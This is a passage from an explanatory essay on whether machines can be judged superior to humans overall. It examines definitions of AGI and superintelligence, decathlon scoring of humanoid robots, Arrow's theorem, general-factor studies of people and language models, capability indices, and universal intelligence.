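One way to stop people from skewing the count by splitting tasks is to weight each task by the money spent on it, because cutting a job into ten pieces doesn't change the total wage. But machines change prices. In an economy that spends £60 million a year on driving and £40 million on nursing, a machine that only drives, but does it better than people, covers 60 per cent of the work by value. If it makes driving so cheap that people spend only £5 million on it, the machine's share falls to 11 per cent, though it drives as well as before. Forecasters can avoid this by fixing the list of tasks and their prices on a particular date, but the threshold will then describe the economy as it was before the machines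 changed it.

### Good, Bostrom, OpenAI and a petition

The strictest well-known definition comes from I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which describes a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Such a machine would be much better than every human at everything mental. Good reasoned that it could also design even better machines, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. His definition is stricter than this argument needs, since a machine that surpassed humans only at designing machines could do the same.

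Nick Bostrom's definitions are coverage thresholds set close to 100 per cent. In 1998 he required a superintelligence to be much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), it had to greatly exceed human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. "Practically" and "virtually" allow for trivial exceptions that would disqualify a machine if it had to be better at everything. But the definitions don't establish how many domains there are, so a machine that fell short only in understanding people could have one exception on one list of domains and fifty on another.

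Small changes of wording can greatly change which machines count as superintelligent. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, an October 2025 petition to prohibit the development of superintelligence, describes it as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The campaign's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at *most* cognitive tasks. A machine that beat everybody at 60 per cent of cognitive tasks would meet the press release's definition but not the petition's. A government that agreed to the prohibition would need to know which definition was meant before deciding whether to stop the machine's makers.

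OpenAI has also used two definitions of AGI. Its charter refers to "most economically valuable work", which sets the threshold somewhere above half of that work. *Our vision for the future of AGI* instead refers to systems that are "generally smarter than humans", which most naturally means smarter on balance. A system like Robot A could meet the charter's definition without being smarter on balance, and one like Robot B could be smarter on balance without meeting the charter's definition.

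"Human-level" has the same ambiguity. Pablo and Leo write in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki that it can mean AI that matches people in each of the capacities that make up intelligence, or AI whose capacities match ours in aggregate. They add that in the second case it is unclear how to trade the capacities off against each other, or what would justify the trade-offs.

### Robots in the decathlon

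The decathlon is an index with published trade-offs. Athletes compete in ten events, and a formula converts each result into points. In the running events, with a time of *T* seconds, it is

points = *A*(*B* − *T*)^*C*

and in the jumps and throws, with a mark of *M*, it is

points = *A*(*M* − *B*)^*C*

Officials measure *M* in centimetres for jumps and in metres for throws, and round the points down. *B* is the performance that earns zero points, while *A* and *C* determine how fast the points rise. *C* is above 1 in every event, so each improvement of the same size earns more points than the last.

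No robot has completed a decathlon, but robots at the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games produced marks in five of its events. The running times and high jump below are the Beijing results from Global Times' *Games close, China’s humanoid robots race on* (2026). The long jump mark is the 7.97 metres that won the running long jump, according to LaPresse's *World Humanoid Robot Games, l'oro nel salto in lungo* (2026), though only six of the 21 teams managed a valid jump. The Games also had a standing long jump, with a mark of 4.83 metres, but decathletes take a run-up. The last column shows the points Kevin Mayer of France earned when he set the decathlon world record in 2018.

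| Event | *A* | *B* | *C* | Best robot | Robot points | Mayer's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 25.4347 | 18 | 1.81 | 8.64 s | 1,456 | 963 |
| Long jump | 0.14354 | 220 | 1.4 | 7.97 m | 1,053 | 1,010 |
| Shot put | 51.39 | 1.5 | 1.05 | none | 0 | 851 |
| High jump | 0.8465 | 75 | 1.42 | 3.40 m | 2,336 | 850 |
| 400 metres | 1.53775 | 82 | 1.81 | 38.15 s | 1,441 | 889 |
| 110 m hurdles | 5.74352 | 28.5 | 1.92 | none | 0 | 1,007 |
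| Discus | 12.91 | 4 | 1.1 | none | 0 | 882 |
| Pole vault | 0.2797 | 100 | 1.35 | none | 0 | 1,051 |
| Javelin | 10.14 | 7 | 1.08 | none | 0 | 918 |
| 1,500 metres | 0.03768 | 480 | 1.85 | 2:21.64 | 1,800 | 705 |
| Total | | | | | 8,086 | 9,126 |

A single robot with all these marks and no points in the other five events would have lost to Mayer by 1,040 points. With the standing long jump in place of the running one, its total would have been 7,383. Counting the high jump favors the robots, because it too was a standing jump, made from two feet, and the rules require human high jumpers to take off from one.

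The robots aren't better than Mayer at everything, because he can throw, hurdle and vault. They beat his marks in exactly five of the ten events, so they aren't better at most of them either. Against the best human specialist in each event, they win only four, because they don't beat the human long jump record of 8.95 metres.

But the robots' pooled total could soon pass Mayer's, even with zeros in five events. If a robot high-jumped 4.19 metres and everything else stayed the same, the total would be 9,134 points. The index would then rank a machine that couldn't throw a javelin or clear a hurdle above one of the best all-round athletes in history. That jump is only 79 centimetres higher than the robots' best in 2026, and they had added more than two metres in the previous year.

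This can happen because the formula has no upper limit and its designers fitted it to human performances. Sotomayor's human record of 2.45 metres earns 1,244 points. The people who chose *A*, *B* and *C* did not have to consider how many points a jump of 3.40 or 4.19 metres should earn.

Even between two humans, the choice of scoring formula has decided who was better. Daley Thompson of Great Britain won the 1984 Olympic decathlon with 8,797 points, one short of the world record that Jürgen Hingsen of West Germany had set that summer. Officials later re-read a photo finish and gave Thompson another point, which tied the record. Under new scoring tables, in use from 1985, Thompson's performance was worth 8,847 points and Hingsen's 8,832, so Thompson became the sole record holder. Both sets of tables were reasonable, and a gap of 15 points in nearly 9,000 is small enough that the choice between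 them can change the result.

### Arrow's theorem

A wiser committee would not necessarily find the one correct way to combine scores, because the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, under certain conditions, no way of doing so is acceptable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), he asked which procedures can turn many people's preferences among policies or candidates into one collective ordering from better to worse. The same mathematics applies if abilities replace the voters and robots replace the candidates.

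A simple case shows where the trouble comes from. Three robots, X, Y and Z, have these rankings:

| Ability | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | X | Y | Z |
| Dexterity | Y | Z | X |
| Conversation | Z | X | Y |

Comparing abilities by "better at most things" doesn't always identify a best candidate. X can be better than Y at two out of three abilities, while Y is better than Z at two and Z is better than X at two. Each of the three is then worse than one of the others at most things.

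Arrow showed that the problem goes beyond counting majorities. Applied to abilities, his conditions are these:

1. The only information is who ranks above whom on each ability, with no measure of by how much.
2. The result ranks every pair, allowing ties, and never goes round in a circle.
3. The rule works for any combination of rankings.
4. A robot that is better at every ability is better overall.
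5. Whether X ranks above Y overall depends only on how X and Y compare with each other, and not on Z.
6. No single ability settles every comparison by itself.

No rule can meet all these conditions when there are two or more abilities and at least three robots, though each condition looks mild. The proof shrinks the group of abilities that can settle the overall ranking. Suppose that whenever strength and dexterity agree, they settle the ranking regardless of conversation. In the table, both rank Y above Z, so Y is above Z overall. If X is also above Z overall, then the order of X and Z follows strength alone, because Z is above X in both dexterity and conversation. If X is not above Z, then X must be below Y, because Y is above Z and circles are forbidden. The order of X and Y then follows dexterity alone, because X is above Y in both strength and conversation.

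Either way, one ability has overridden the other two in the ranking of some pair of robots. By the fifth condition, it must do so for that pair whatever the third robot's scores are, and a similar argument extends this to every other pair. The starting assumption is also easy to justify. By the fourth condition, all the abilities together decide any comparison on which they agree, and repeatedly splitting the group in the same way reduces it to a single ability. That ability settles every comparison, which the sixth condition forbids.

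*Intradimensional single-peakedness and the multidimensional Arrow problem* (List 2002) proved a related result for groups in which each person judges the options along several dimensions. The risk there is that a single person dictates the result or a single dimension dominates it.

### "Healthier", "more athletic", "more intelligent"

In *Multidimensional Adjectives* (2023), the philosophers D'Ambrosio and Hedden apply the theorem to words like "healthy". Health depends on the heart, the muscles and joints, freedom from disease and so on. If Arrow's conditions all governed "healthier", nobody could be healthier than anybody else overall, only in some respect. The same is true of "more intelligent" if Winfield is right that there are several kinds of intelligence.

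D'Ambrosio and Hedden find this conclusion implausible because people use such words successfully all the time, so at least one of the conditions must be false for most of these words. They consider it almost indisputable that whoever is better in every respect is better overall, and reasonable to deny that one dimension settles everything, so the other conditions are better candidates for rejection.

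The condition that only rankings count is the easiest to give up. A stopwatch shows how much faster one runner is as well as which is faster. If it also makes sense to compare a gain in speed with a gain in strength, a weighted index meets all the remaining conditions. Scores with a true zero, such as kilograms lifted, can be multiplied, which allows a comparison without a common unit. A robot that lifts four times as much as a porter and walks half as fast has twice the porter's combined score (4 × ½), whether the loads are measured in kilograms or pounds. But a single zero makes the whole product zero, so Robot A would score zero because of the angry tenants, as would the robots in the decathlon.

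Some dimensions lack such a rich scale. In *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, Hedden and Nebel use the example of "democratic", which depends both on whether a country holds elections, a yes-or-no matter, and on its turnout, a percentage. Similarly, we can measure the weight a robot can lift in kilograms, but we may only be able to judge its tact with a bereaved tenant as "better" or "worse".

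Another solution is to drop the requirement to rank every pair. Dominance satisfies all the other conditions by not ranking robots with different strengths.

Arrow's theorem is therefore a weaker objection to "superior overall" than it first appears. With good measurements, many rules for combining the dimensions are acceptable, and the difficulty is choosing among them. D'Ambrosio and Hedden conclude that comparisons of this kind are often vague. On their account, a comparison is determinately true if it is true under every way of combining the dimensions that the context allows, determinately false if it is false under all of them, and indeterminate otherwise. By this test, Robot C is determinately better than the caretaker, and Robot A is a borderline case. Robot B is also determinately better, provided that everyone agrees that heavy work makes up more than a sixth of the job and that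 the marks need no cap.

Their discussion of "athletic" raises a harder problem for comparing robots with humans. They allow that agility may matter less than speed and endurance to a horse's athleticism, but more to a basketball player's. A horse and a player with identical scores on these traits could then differ in how athletic they are. If the right weights depend on the kind of thing being judged, comparing a robot with a human requires a third set of weights that suits both, and people have had little practice choosing one.

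### Neither better, nor worse, nor equal

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two things can be related in a fourth way besides better, worse and equal, which she calls *parity*. Mozart seems neither more nor less creative than Michelangelo. They aren't equal, because if they were, a slightly improved Michelangelo would be more creative than Mozart, and he doesn't seem to be. Chang also denies that they are incomparable. A hopeless painter is clearly less creative than Mozart, and she doubts that improving the painter by small steps could ever make the comparison impossible. If Chang is right, a robot and a person could be on a par, and a modest upgrade would not make the robot superior.

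D'Ambrosio and Hedden favour a different explanation, based on vagueness. Suppose a series of women all have slightly worse joints than Bill, but each has a slightly healthier heart than the one before. The first is less healthy than Bill and the last is healthier, but no particular woman seems to be the first who is at least as healthy as he is. Blurred boundaries like this are typical of vague words, such as "tall" and "bald". They think that when Bill is compared with a woman in the middle of the series, one of them is at least as healthy as the other, but it may be indeterminate which.

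The two views have much the same consequence for somebody waiting to see a forecast come true. If we replace the women with successive models of robot, there will be years when "robots are now superior" is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. That period will eventually end as robots improve in their remaining weak areas.

### Human-level and already far ahead

According to a well-known argument, this improvement will mean that the first machine to equal people at everything is already far better than they are at most things. AI Impacts gives a short version of the argument, which has four premises when written out in full.

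1. A "human-level" machine is at least as good as a human at every skill.
2. Machines reach human level at different skills at different times.
3. A machine keeps the skills that its predecessors had, and those skills go on improving while the last ones catch up.
4. Human performance is not a ceiling, so there is room to improve beyond it.

When machines match people at the last skill, they will therefore be well above human level at the earlier ones. Suppose there are ten skills, machines match people at a new one every two years, and each skill then improves by a tenth of the human level every year. By the time machines match people at the tenth, the first will have improved for 18 years and be 180 per cent above human level, and the average lead across all ten will be 90 per cent. If machines had matched people at all ten within a single year, no lead would be more than 10 per cent. The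 argument therefore holds only if there is a long gap between the first skill and the last, and progress in between is fast.

History supports a long gap between machines surpassing humans at some skills and at others. Programs were beating the best people at chess by the end of the 1990s and at Go about two decades later, while in 2026 robots that could outrun any human still struggled to pass a baton. A single training method that improved all the remaining skills at once might make progress more even, but it would not remove the large leads that machines already have in arithmetic or chess.

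Software can easily keep old skills while adding new ones, because a general program can run a chess program when it needs one, but this is much harder for bodies. Live Science quotes the robotics analyst Scott Walter as attributing the Beijing records to "mostly mechanical optimization to perform a single task extremely well". If Lightning's blades were replaced with hands that could mend locks, it would have more weight to carry. An all-round robot could therefore be slower than today's specialists and perhaps slower than a good human sprinter. Skills will also not always keep improving, since a manufacturer has little reason to pay for better snow-clearing once its robot can clear the path.

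The lack of a ceiling also applies to some skills more than others. A machine can't play noughts and crosses better than a person who plays it perfectly, and it can't greatly surpass a careful adult at reading a telephone number aloud, except in speed. How many skills have such limits again depends on how one divides them up. With these corrections, the argument supports a lead at many mental skills, which is what AI Impacts claims, but not necessarily a large lead at most skills when physical ones are included.

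It also depends heavily on taking "human-level" to mean at least as good as people at every skill. A machine that only matched people on balance would be better at some skills and worse at others, and one that only matched them at a set share of tasks could still fail completely at the rest. AI Impacts warns that predictions about human-level machines may come true before any machine fully qualifies, because a machine with one or two remaining weaknesses could already do most of what people expected from a human-level one.

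Moravec predicts that machines will reach human intelligence by 2040 and surpass it by 2050. If reaching it means being at least as good as people at every mental skill, machines will surpass people as soon as they reach it, unless they are exactly equal at every skill, so there would be no reason to expect a ten-year gap. The timetable makes more sense if machines match people on balance by 2040 and need another decade to overcome their last weaknesses.

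## Whether mental ability can be put on one scale

Machines can match people overall only if there is a single scale for comparing them. Psychologists have had such a scale for people's mental abilities for over a century, but it works only partly, and much less well for comparing people with machines.

### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* calls this one of the most replicated findings in psychology. In UK Biobank, a large British health study, thousands of volunteers took four short tests of reasoning and mental speed. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.4 between scores on the different tests,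 on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 means a perfect one.

These correlations are modest. Suppose that two tests correlate at 0.35 and that scores on both follow a bell curve. If we pick two people at random, the one who does better on the first test will also do better on the second about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

A *general factor*, or *g*, is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the correlation among scores on different tests. One way to find it is to look for the weighted total of the scores that captures as much as possible of their *variance*, the spread between people. If there are *k* tests and every pair correlates at *r*, the best total captures a share of

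(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

For four tests at 0.4, that is 2.2/4, or 55 per cent, the same share the UK Biobank researchers found by this method. A stricter method, which counts only what the tests have in common, gave 40 per cent. The difference matters because the simple formula gives 25 per cent for four tests even when they are uncorrelated. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, *g* typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance in intelligence tests, so one number leaves out about half of the differences between people, which concern particular abilities.

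A person's position on the scale hardly depends on who chose the tests, provided the tests are varied. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites a study in which psychologists extracted *g* from independently designed sets of tests and found that the results correlated at more than 0.95. Somebody who comes near the top on one set will therefore come near the top on another.

Nobody knows why the tests correlate. *g* could be a real property of the mind that causes good scores, or it could be a summary of the scores, like a cost-of-living index, which doesn't cause the prices in it. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 how a general factor could arise without any general ability. If the mind has 100 small, unrelated processes and each test draws on 50 of them at random, two tests will share about 25. That gives a correlation of about 0.5, though no process is more general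 than any other. If Thomson was right, a machine that solved the same tests by different processes, with less overlap from test to test, could do very well on one and very badly on another.

### Between people and machines

Whatever causes it, *g* describes differences within a group. If everyone had the same scores, there would be no differences to correlate and no *g*, however clever they were. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, stress that *g* is a feature of the population sampled and does not measure how general any one member's ability is.

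A single scale doesn't describe one person's mental ability very well. *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* reports on 101 young adults who did nine mental tasks on 100 occasions over six months. The general factor was much weaker across each person's good and bad days than across different people, and the pattern varied from person to person.

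A pattern that holds among people and also among machines can reverse when the two groups are put together, as these invented scores show.

| | Puzzles | Science exam |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80 | 20 |
| Ben | 90 | 30 |
| Cath | 100 | 40 |
| Machine 1 | 10 | 60 |
| Machine 2 | 20 | 70 |
| Machine 3 | 30 | 80 |

Puzzle and science scores are perfectly correlated among the people and among the machines, but across all six the correlation is −0.82. Machine 3 has the highest science score but does worse than Ann on puzzles. A psychologist who had tested only people would expect it to be superb at them.

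### A general factor in language models

Language models have a stronger general factor than people. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) found that it accounted for 66 per cent of the variance across 591 models and 12 benchmarks, compared with the 40 to 50 per cent they considered typical for humans. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 per cent for 156 models on 10 benchmarks, and Krakauer found 90 per cent for 19 models on five.

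These figures don't show that the models are more generally intelligent than people. A group of toddlers and adults would also have a very large general factor, because the adults would do better at everything. Samples of language models have the same problem because they often include models released years apart. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, gives this warning about its own finding of a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. Some of its data run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank Claude Opus 4.5 higher.

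Comparing models of similar age removes most of this effect, but leaves few models to compare. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that the general factor accounted for 92 per cent of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 per cent among four models from September 2024 onwards. He suggests that newer models, which companies train to reason at length, have begun to specialise. The 64 per cent figure is weak evidence, as he acknowledges, because even with random scores for four models on four benchmarks, the general factor would typically account for more than half of the variance.

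The choice of benchmarks matters too. Ilić and Gignac refused to call their factor "artificial general intelligence", partly because their benchmarks were too similar and true AGI should also be evident in spatial tests. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts their single factor with a 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues, which found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that a general factor captured about half the variance in Epoch's data. The next dimension was barely distinguishable from noise. Models seemed to score high on it if they were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

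The post offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one ability governs all the tasks, so a company that improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and companies improve them all because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. But a machine's last weaknesses could take far longer to overcome in the contingent world, because somebody would have to work on each one separately. The post treats Claude's distinctive profile as slight evidence for the contingent world.

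### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Despite these reservations, Epoch publishes a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and can compare models that never took the same test, provided that other models link them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

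*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is the slope, which measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A statistical program finds the values of all three that best fit the known scores. The curve has the same shape as the one for chess ratings, with a benchmark in place of the opponent. When *C* equals *D*, the expected score is 50 per cent. The benchmark WeirdML has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.08, so a model rated 140 should score 39 per cent on it and a model rated 150 should score 59 per cent. ARC-AGI is equally difficult but has a slope of 0.21, so the same two models should score 25 and 72 per cent.

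Epoch fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. It could have given them 0 and 1 instead, so a model with 150 points is not 15 per cent more capable than one with 130.

The formula relies on a stronger assumption than an ordinary weighted total does, namely that a model with a higher *C* will, apart from noise, score higher on every benchmark. That is a fair approximation for language models, which mostly improve on many things together.

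### Putting people on the index

General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* tries to add people to this scale by treating groups of them as if they were models. It uses the version of the scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index. GPT-5 has a capability of 2.81 on that version.

| Group or model | Estimated capability |
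|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.54 |
| GPT-5 | 2.81 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 |
| Top performer | 4.53 |

The order looks sensible, but the researchers got it only after removing eight of the 38 benchmarks. With all 38 included, average people ranked above the domain experts. The eight were tests, such as common-sense questions and visual puzzles, that are easy for people but have been hard for AI. Average people had mostly taken these tests, while experts had taken science exams. The scale measures a test's difficulty by how much AI models struggle with it, so average people got a lot of credit for answering common-sense questions.

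Missing data was part of the problem. When the researchers filled some gaps by assuming that experts would ace any test on which average people scored over 90 per cent, most of the expert groups moved back above the average. But more data would not remove the underlying conflict, because no single order of difficulty can fit both people and many AI models. Average people scored 77 per cent on the first set of ARC-AGI puzzles, whereas highly skilled people from other fields scored 22 per cent on a difficult selection of GPQA science questions, where guessing gives 25. Many AI models did better on the science than on the puzzles.

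People can therefore be placed on the scale if it covers only technical and scientific tests. That comparison is legitimate, but it excludes the tests on which people had the clearest advantage, so it is weak evidence of which side is better overall. The human figures also come from very few scores. The "top performer" combines a top player of a geography test with a mathematician who won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and nobody has shown that either could match the other's performance.

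Hernández-Orallo and colleagues measure the ability of a person or machine without ranking it against a population. They plot the individual's success rate against the difficulty of the problems and take two measurements from the curve. *Capability* is the area under it. *Generality* is greater when success is concentrated at the easy end, as it is for somebody who solves everything up to a certain difficulty and nothing beyond. Two candidates can therefore have the same average success rate but differ in generality, if one solves all the easy problems and the other fails at one whole type of problem. On one set of letter puzzles, a person was more general than a program but less capable. The method needs a measure of difficulty that suits both people and machines, such as the memory a problem requires, but a problem that needs little memory may still be hard for one of them.

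### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to remove people from the definition altogether. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they defined an agent's intelligence as its average success in every environment that a computer could simulate, giving more weight to simpler ones:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every *μ* in *E*

Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the intelligence score, and *π* is the agent, meaning a complete rule for what to do after any sequence of events. *E* is the set of all computable environments, and *μ* is one of them, a world that responds to the agent's actions and gives rewards. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K*(*μ*) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it, and each extra bit halves the environment's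 weight in the score.

Suppose there were only two environments: a switchboard, where the agent presses whichever button lights up, and a market, where it must haggle. The switchboard takes a program of 3 bits and the market takes one of 6 (real programs would be much longer), so their weights are 1/8 and 1/64. A robot scores 0.9 at the switchboard and 0.1 in the market, while a person scores 0.5 and 1.

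- Robot: 0.9/8 + 0.1/64 = 0.114
- Person: 0.5/8 + 1/64 = 0.078

The robot is more intelligent by this measure, mainly because pressing lit buttons is simpler than haggling and therefore counts for more.

However, a program's length depends on its programming language, and so on the *reference machine*, the idealised computer that runs it. On another reference machine, with haggling almost built in, the market might take 3 bits and the switchboard 6. The robot's score would then fall to 0.027 and the person's would rise to 0.133. By this measure, the person would be about five times as intelligent as the robot, even though the robot, the person and the environments had not changed.

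Jan Leike and Hutter himself proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that for any computable way of behaving, however foolish, some reference machine gives it a score as close as we like to the maximum. For example, a stone would score near the maximum if we chose a machine whose shortest program produces a world that rewards sitting still. They concluded that the measure is entirely subjective.

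They also proved that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments. If two agents ever behave differently, some environment rewards the first agent's action at that moment and punishes the second agent from then on. Even a stone does better than a person in some environment, so "better at everything" can be true only of a limited list of tasks.

A reference machine with a built-in world for stones is rigged, and using a simple, ordinary one instead rules out the worst cases. But ordinary programming languages also differ in which programs they make short. Changing the reference machine provably alters every program's length by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator between the two machines. In the example that number was only 3, which was enough to reverse the result. A translator of 100 bits could change a weight by a factor of about 10³⁰.

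Experience should eventually correct a bad starting point for an agent that only makes predictions, because it sees how they turn out, but it may not do so for an agent that has to act. Leike and Hutter considered AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score for a given reference machine. With an unlucky choice of machine, AIXI begins almost certain that any departure from a fixed routine leads to permanently low reward, so it always follows the routine and never finds out that this is false.

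Legg and Hutter now use the score more loosely. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report they both worked on, says the score isn't meant literally and uses it to show that intelligence is a matter of degree. If all computable tasks seem too many, the report suggests limiting the environments to tasks of "current and future human interest". That is sensible, but it requires someone to choose the tasks, which the measure was meant to avoid. The looser use is enough for very large differences, since an agent that does better in nearly all the environments that matter will score higher under almost any reasonable choice of weights.

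In any case, nobody can calculate an exact score, because no program can find the shortest program for every environment.

### A score from human tests

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of statistical work on human test scores and which underlies most modern intelligence tests. The paper divides mental ability into ten domains, each worth 10 points out of 100.

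| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so its score describes AI at that time. It scores at least as high as GPT-4 in every domain, so the weights can't reverse their order, but they do affect how close each model seems to 100. GPT-5 would score 74 if the first three domains, which are the most like school subjects, counted for 20 points each and the other seven shared the remaining 40. It would score 49 if those three counted for only 5 points each.

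The paper says that equal weights give priority to breadth, but the total score also depends on how one divides the mind into domains. Three of the ten domains are for memory. If they were merged into one, with GPT-5's average score for the three, GPT-5 would score about 65 per cent across eight equal domains. Equal weighting also lets a strength make up for a weakness. An AI system that could never learn anything new but was perfect otherwise would score 90 per cent, which overstates how close it is to a normal adult.

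The choice of weights doesn't affect a score of 100, because a system with full marks in every domain gets 100 under any weights. The definition of AGI as a score of 100 is therefore stricter and more robust than the percentages below it. But full marks mean only that the system has matched a well-educated adult. A system that is a thousand times better at mathematics gets no extra marks, so the score cannot show how far a machine has surpassed people.

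The domains come from patterns in human scores, so they may not be the best way to divide up a machine's abilities. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that AI may need different tests from people, just as children need different tests from adults. Hendrycks and colleagues also exclude motor skills and touch, so a system could score 100 without being able to pick up a cup. They do this because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and moving parts.

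### Whether humans are general

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the computer scientist Yann LeCun, criticize the whole approach in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that humans should not be the model of general intelligence because we aren't general. Evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, they write, and people seem general to themselves only because they can't see their own blind spots. For example, Magnus Carlsen is often considered the greatest chess player ever, but they conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards, because computers beat him easily.

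Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the *no free lunch* theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. In a small example, a program sees the first two digits of a three-digit sequence of 0s and 1s and has to predict the third. There are eight possible sequences, and each two-digit beginning is followed by 0 in one and by 1 in another. Whether the program always repeats the last digit, always switches or always answers 0, it will be right for exactly four of the eight. It can do better only by assuming that some sequences are more likely than others. Goldfeder and colleagues infer that no system can be best at everything, and add that a system with finite energy will do better by concentrating on a few tasks than by spreading its energy over infinitely many.

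The theorem proves less than this, because it treats every possible sequence as equally important, including patternless ones that nobody will ever need to predict. Legg and Hutter's measure gives simple patterns more weight, so a program that expects them can do better than one that doesn't. Genewein and colleagues say that AIXI is guaranteed to beat more specialised algorithms once the range of tasks is broad enough, though AIXI needs unlimited computing power. The argument from finite energy is stronger, because real machines have limits. But tasks overlap, and somebody who learns to read gets better at law, cooking and finding the right train platform. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that shared structure can help, but point out that learning one task can also interfere with another.

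Goldfeder and colleagues report that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied to LeCun by accusing him of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would do well in all computable environments. Elon Musk endorsed the reply. Hassabis argued that the brain is general in the more modest sense that it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have enough of these, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems with what they have.

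The argument that humans aren't general has two premises: that a general mind must cope with any task within realistic limits of time and memory, and that humans cannot. Hassabis rejects the first premise because he counts what a brain could learn with ideal resources, so he can accept the second. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that ability under ideal conditions doesn't matter, and they doubt that the brain would be general even under those conditions. Much of the dispute is therefore about how to use the word "general".

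Goldfeder and colleagues reject the definition based on a well-educated adult as inconsistent, because it calls human abilities general. This is mainly an objection to the name. We can compare a machine with an educated adult whether or not the adult's abilities are general. A robot could also surpass people without being general, because it would only have to beat them at what people can do.

The paper proposes *superhuman adaptable intelligence* in place of AGI. A system with this intelligence can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks beyond their reach. The paper measures this intelligence by how fast a system learns new tasks, which is close to the AI researcher François Chollet's measure of learning. Measuring speed has the practical advantage that nobody has to test every skill in advance.

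But the definition still needs a human standard to determine when a system has exceeded people, although the paper argues against tying benchmarks to human performance. If only learning speed counted, a robot that learned a porter's job in a morning but remained clumsy would beat a trainee who took a month and became excellent. Requiring a system to exceed humans at *any* human task is also as strict as requiring dominance. For tasks outside the human range, the paper requires "utility" but leaves open what that means. Two buyers could disagree about whether a system that can't learn to navigate by echo, as bats do, qualifies if only one of them sees a use for that ability.

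## Whether physical ability can be put on one scale

The usual list of human physical abilities comes from the American psychologist Edwin Fleishman, who from the 1950s to the 1980s studied which abilities explain performance at physical tasks. Hands, McIntyre and Parker (2018), in *The General Motor Ability Hypothesis*, credit him with identifying nine abilities of physical proficiency, such as strength, and eleven *psychomotor* abilities, which concern the control of movement. The careers site Tucareers traces the list of abilities in O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, to his research. O\*NET's *Browse by Abilities* has nine physical, ten psychomotor and twelve sensory abilities. The table groups these 31 abilities and gives examples of machines that have overtaken people at them.

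| Abilities | What they include | Machines ahead of people |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Lifting, sudden bursts of force, repeated effort | Steam cranes and hammers, 19th century |
| Stamina | Exertion over long periods without getting winded | Steam engines, for as long as they had fuel and water |
| Flexibility | Bending, stretching, twisting, reaching | Industrial robot arms, in reach and rotation |
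| Balance and whole-body coordination | Staying upright, moving arms, legs and torso together | Not clearly: robots win races but trip over kerbs |
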